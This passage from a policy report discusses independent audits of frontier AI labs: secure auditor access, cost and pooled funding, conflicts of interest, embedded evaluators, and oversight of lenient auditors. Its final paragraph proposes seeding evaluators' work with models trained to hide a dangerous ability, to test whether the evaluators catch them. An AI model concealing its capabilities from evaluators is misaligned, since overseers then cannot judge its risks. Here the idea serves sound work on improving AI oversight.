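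The adverse inference puts the most pressure on Alder, but it could be unfair if the logs contain, for example, instructions for a real attack. A finding of "insufficient evidence" is fairer when the auditor cannot tell why a lab refused, but it may achieve little if customers buy the model anyway. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence and leave the consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers.

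### Security and cost

Labs can object that sharing more with outsiders makes leaks and theft more likely. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier labs. They suggest that auditors work at the lab or on monitored devices. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", who can read a rival's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Kalkar and colleagues would add security checks on IVOs and revoke the designation of any that mishandled secrets. They admit that nobody has yet established how much protection is enough. Too little protection would deter companies from granting access, but too much would let them suppress findings.

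Technology may help with part of this problem. An evaluator who tests a model through its owner's ordinary interface has to reveal the test questions to the owner. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot, reported in August, in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The system also hid Google's confidential material from AVERI and used hardware checks to help each side trust the process. The pilot still relied on Google in some respects, and it protected only a test of the model, so Alder's auditor would still need a way to read the logs.

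Cost is a weaker objection for the largest labs. Illinois requires audits only of labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost such a lab less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. A small hiring vendor could afford the same audit less easily. Kalkar and colleagues propose sliding-scale fees for their compulsory pooled fund and compare them to the fees drug companies have paid since 1992 for US government review of their products.

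Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the labs pool their money voluntarily, starting with their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This could begin sooner than a compulsory scheme, but the labs could also stop paying. The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which falls far short of the duty that Kalkar and colleagues want. Kalkar and colleagues would also keep companies out of the fund's governance.

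### Scarce experts and lenient auditors

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules may exclude everyone qualified to do the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by making allowances for shareholders and former lab staff, and by letting specialist firms combine their skills under one lead auditor. Kalkar and colleagues want governments to invest in training and certification. They also point out that evaluators and lab employees often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Banning share ownership would not remove these conflicts.

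In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to do this. Embedding could solve much of the access problem, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun. They also worry that evaluation on the labs' terms will come to seem normal.

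If auditors compete for clients, the lenient ones may win. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, to keep labs from shopping around for weaker terms, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by having the administrator of their pooled fund, rather than the company, select the evaluator. This is similar to the random assignment in Gujarat but gives more weight to skill.

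The proposed oversight body would also inspect a random sample of evaluations. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments. The paper also borrows the forensic science practice of mixing simulated cases with known answers into an evaluator's ordinary work. For example, an examiner could secretly give an evaluator a model trained to hide a dangerous ability, to see whether the evaluator found and reported it. This could work where a back-check would not, because the examiner would already know the right answer.
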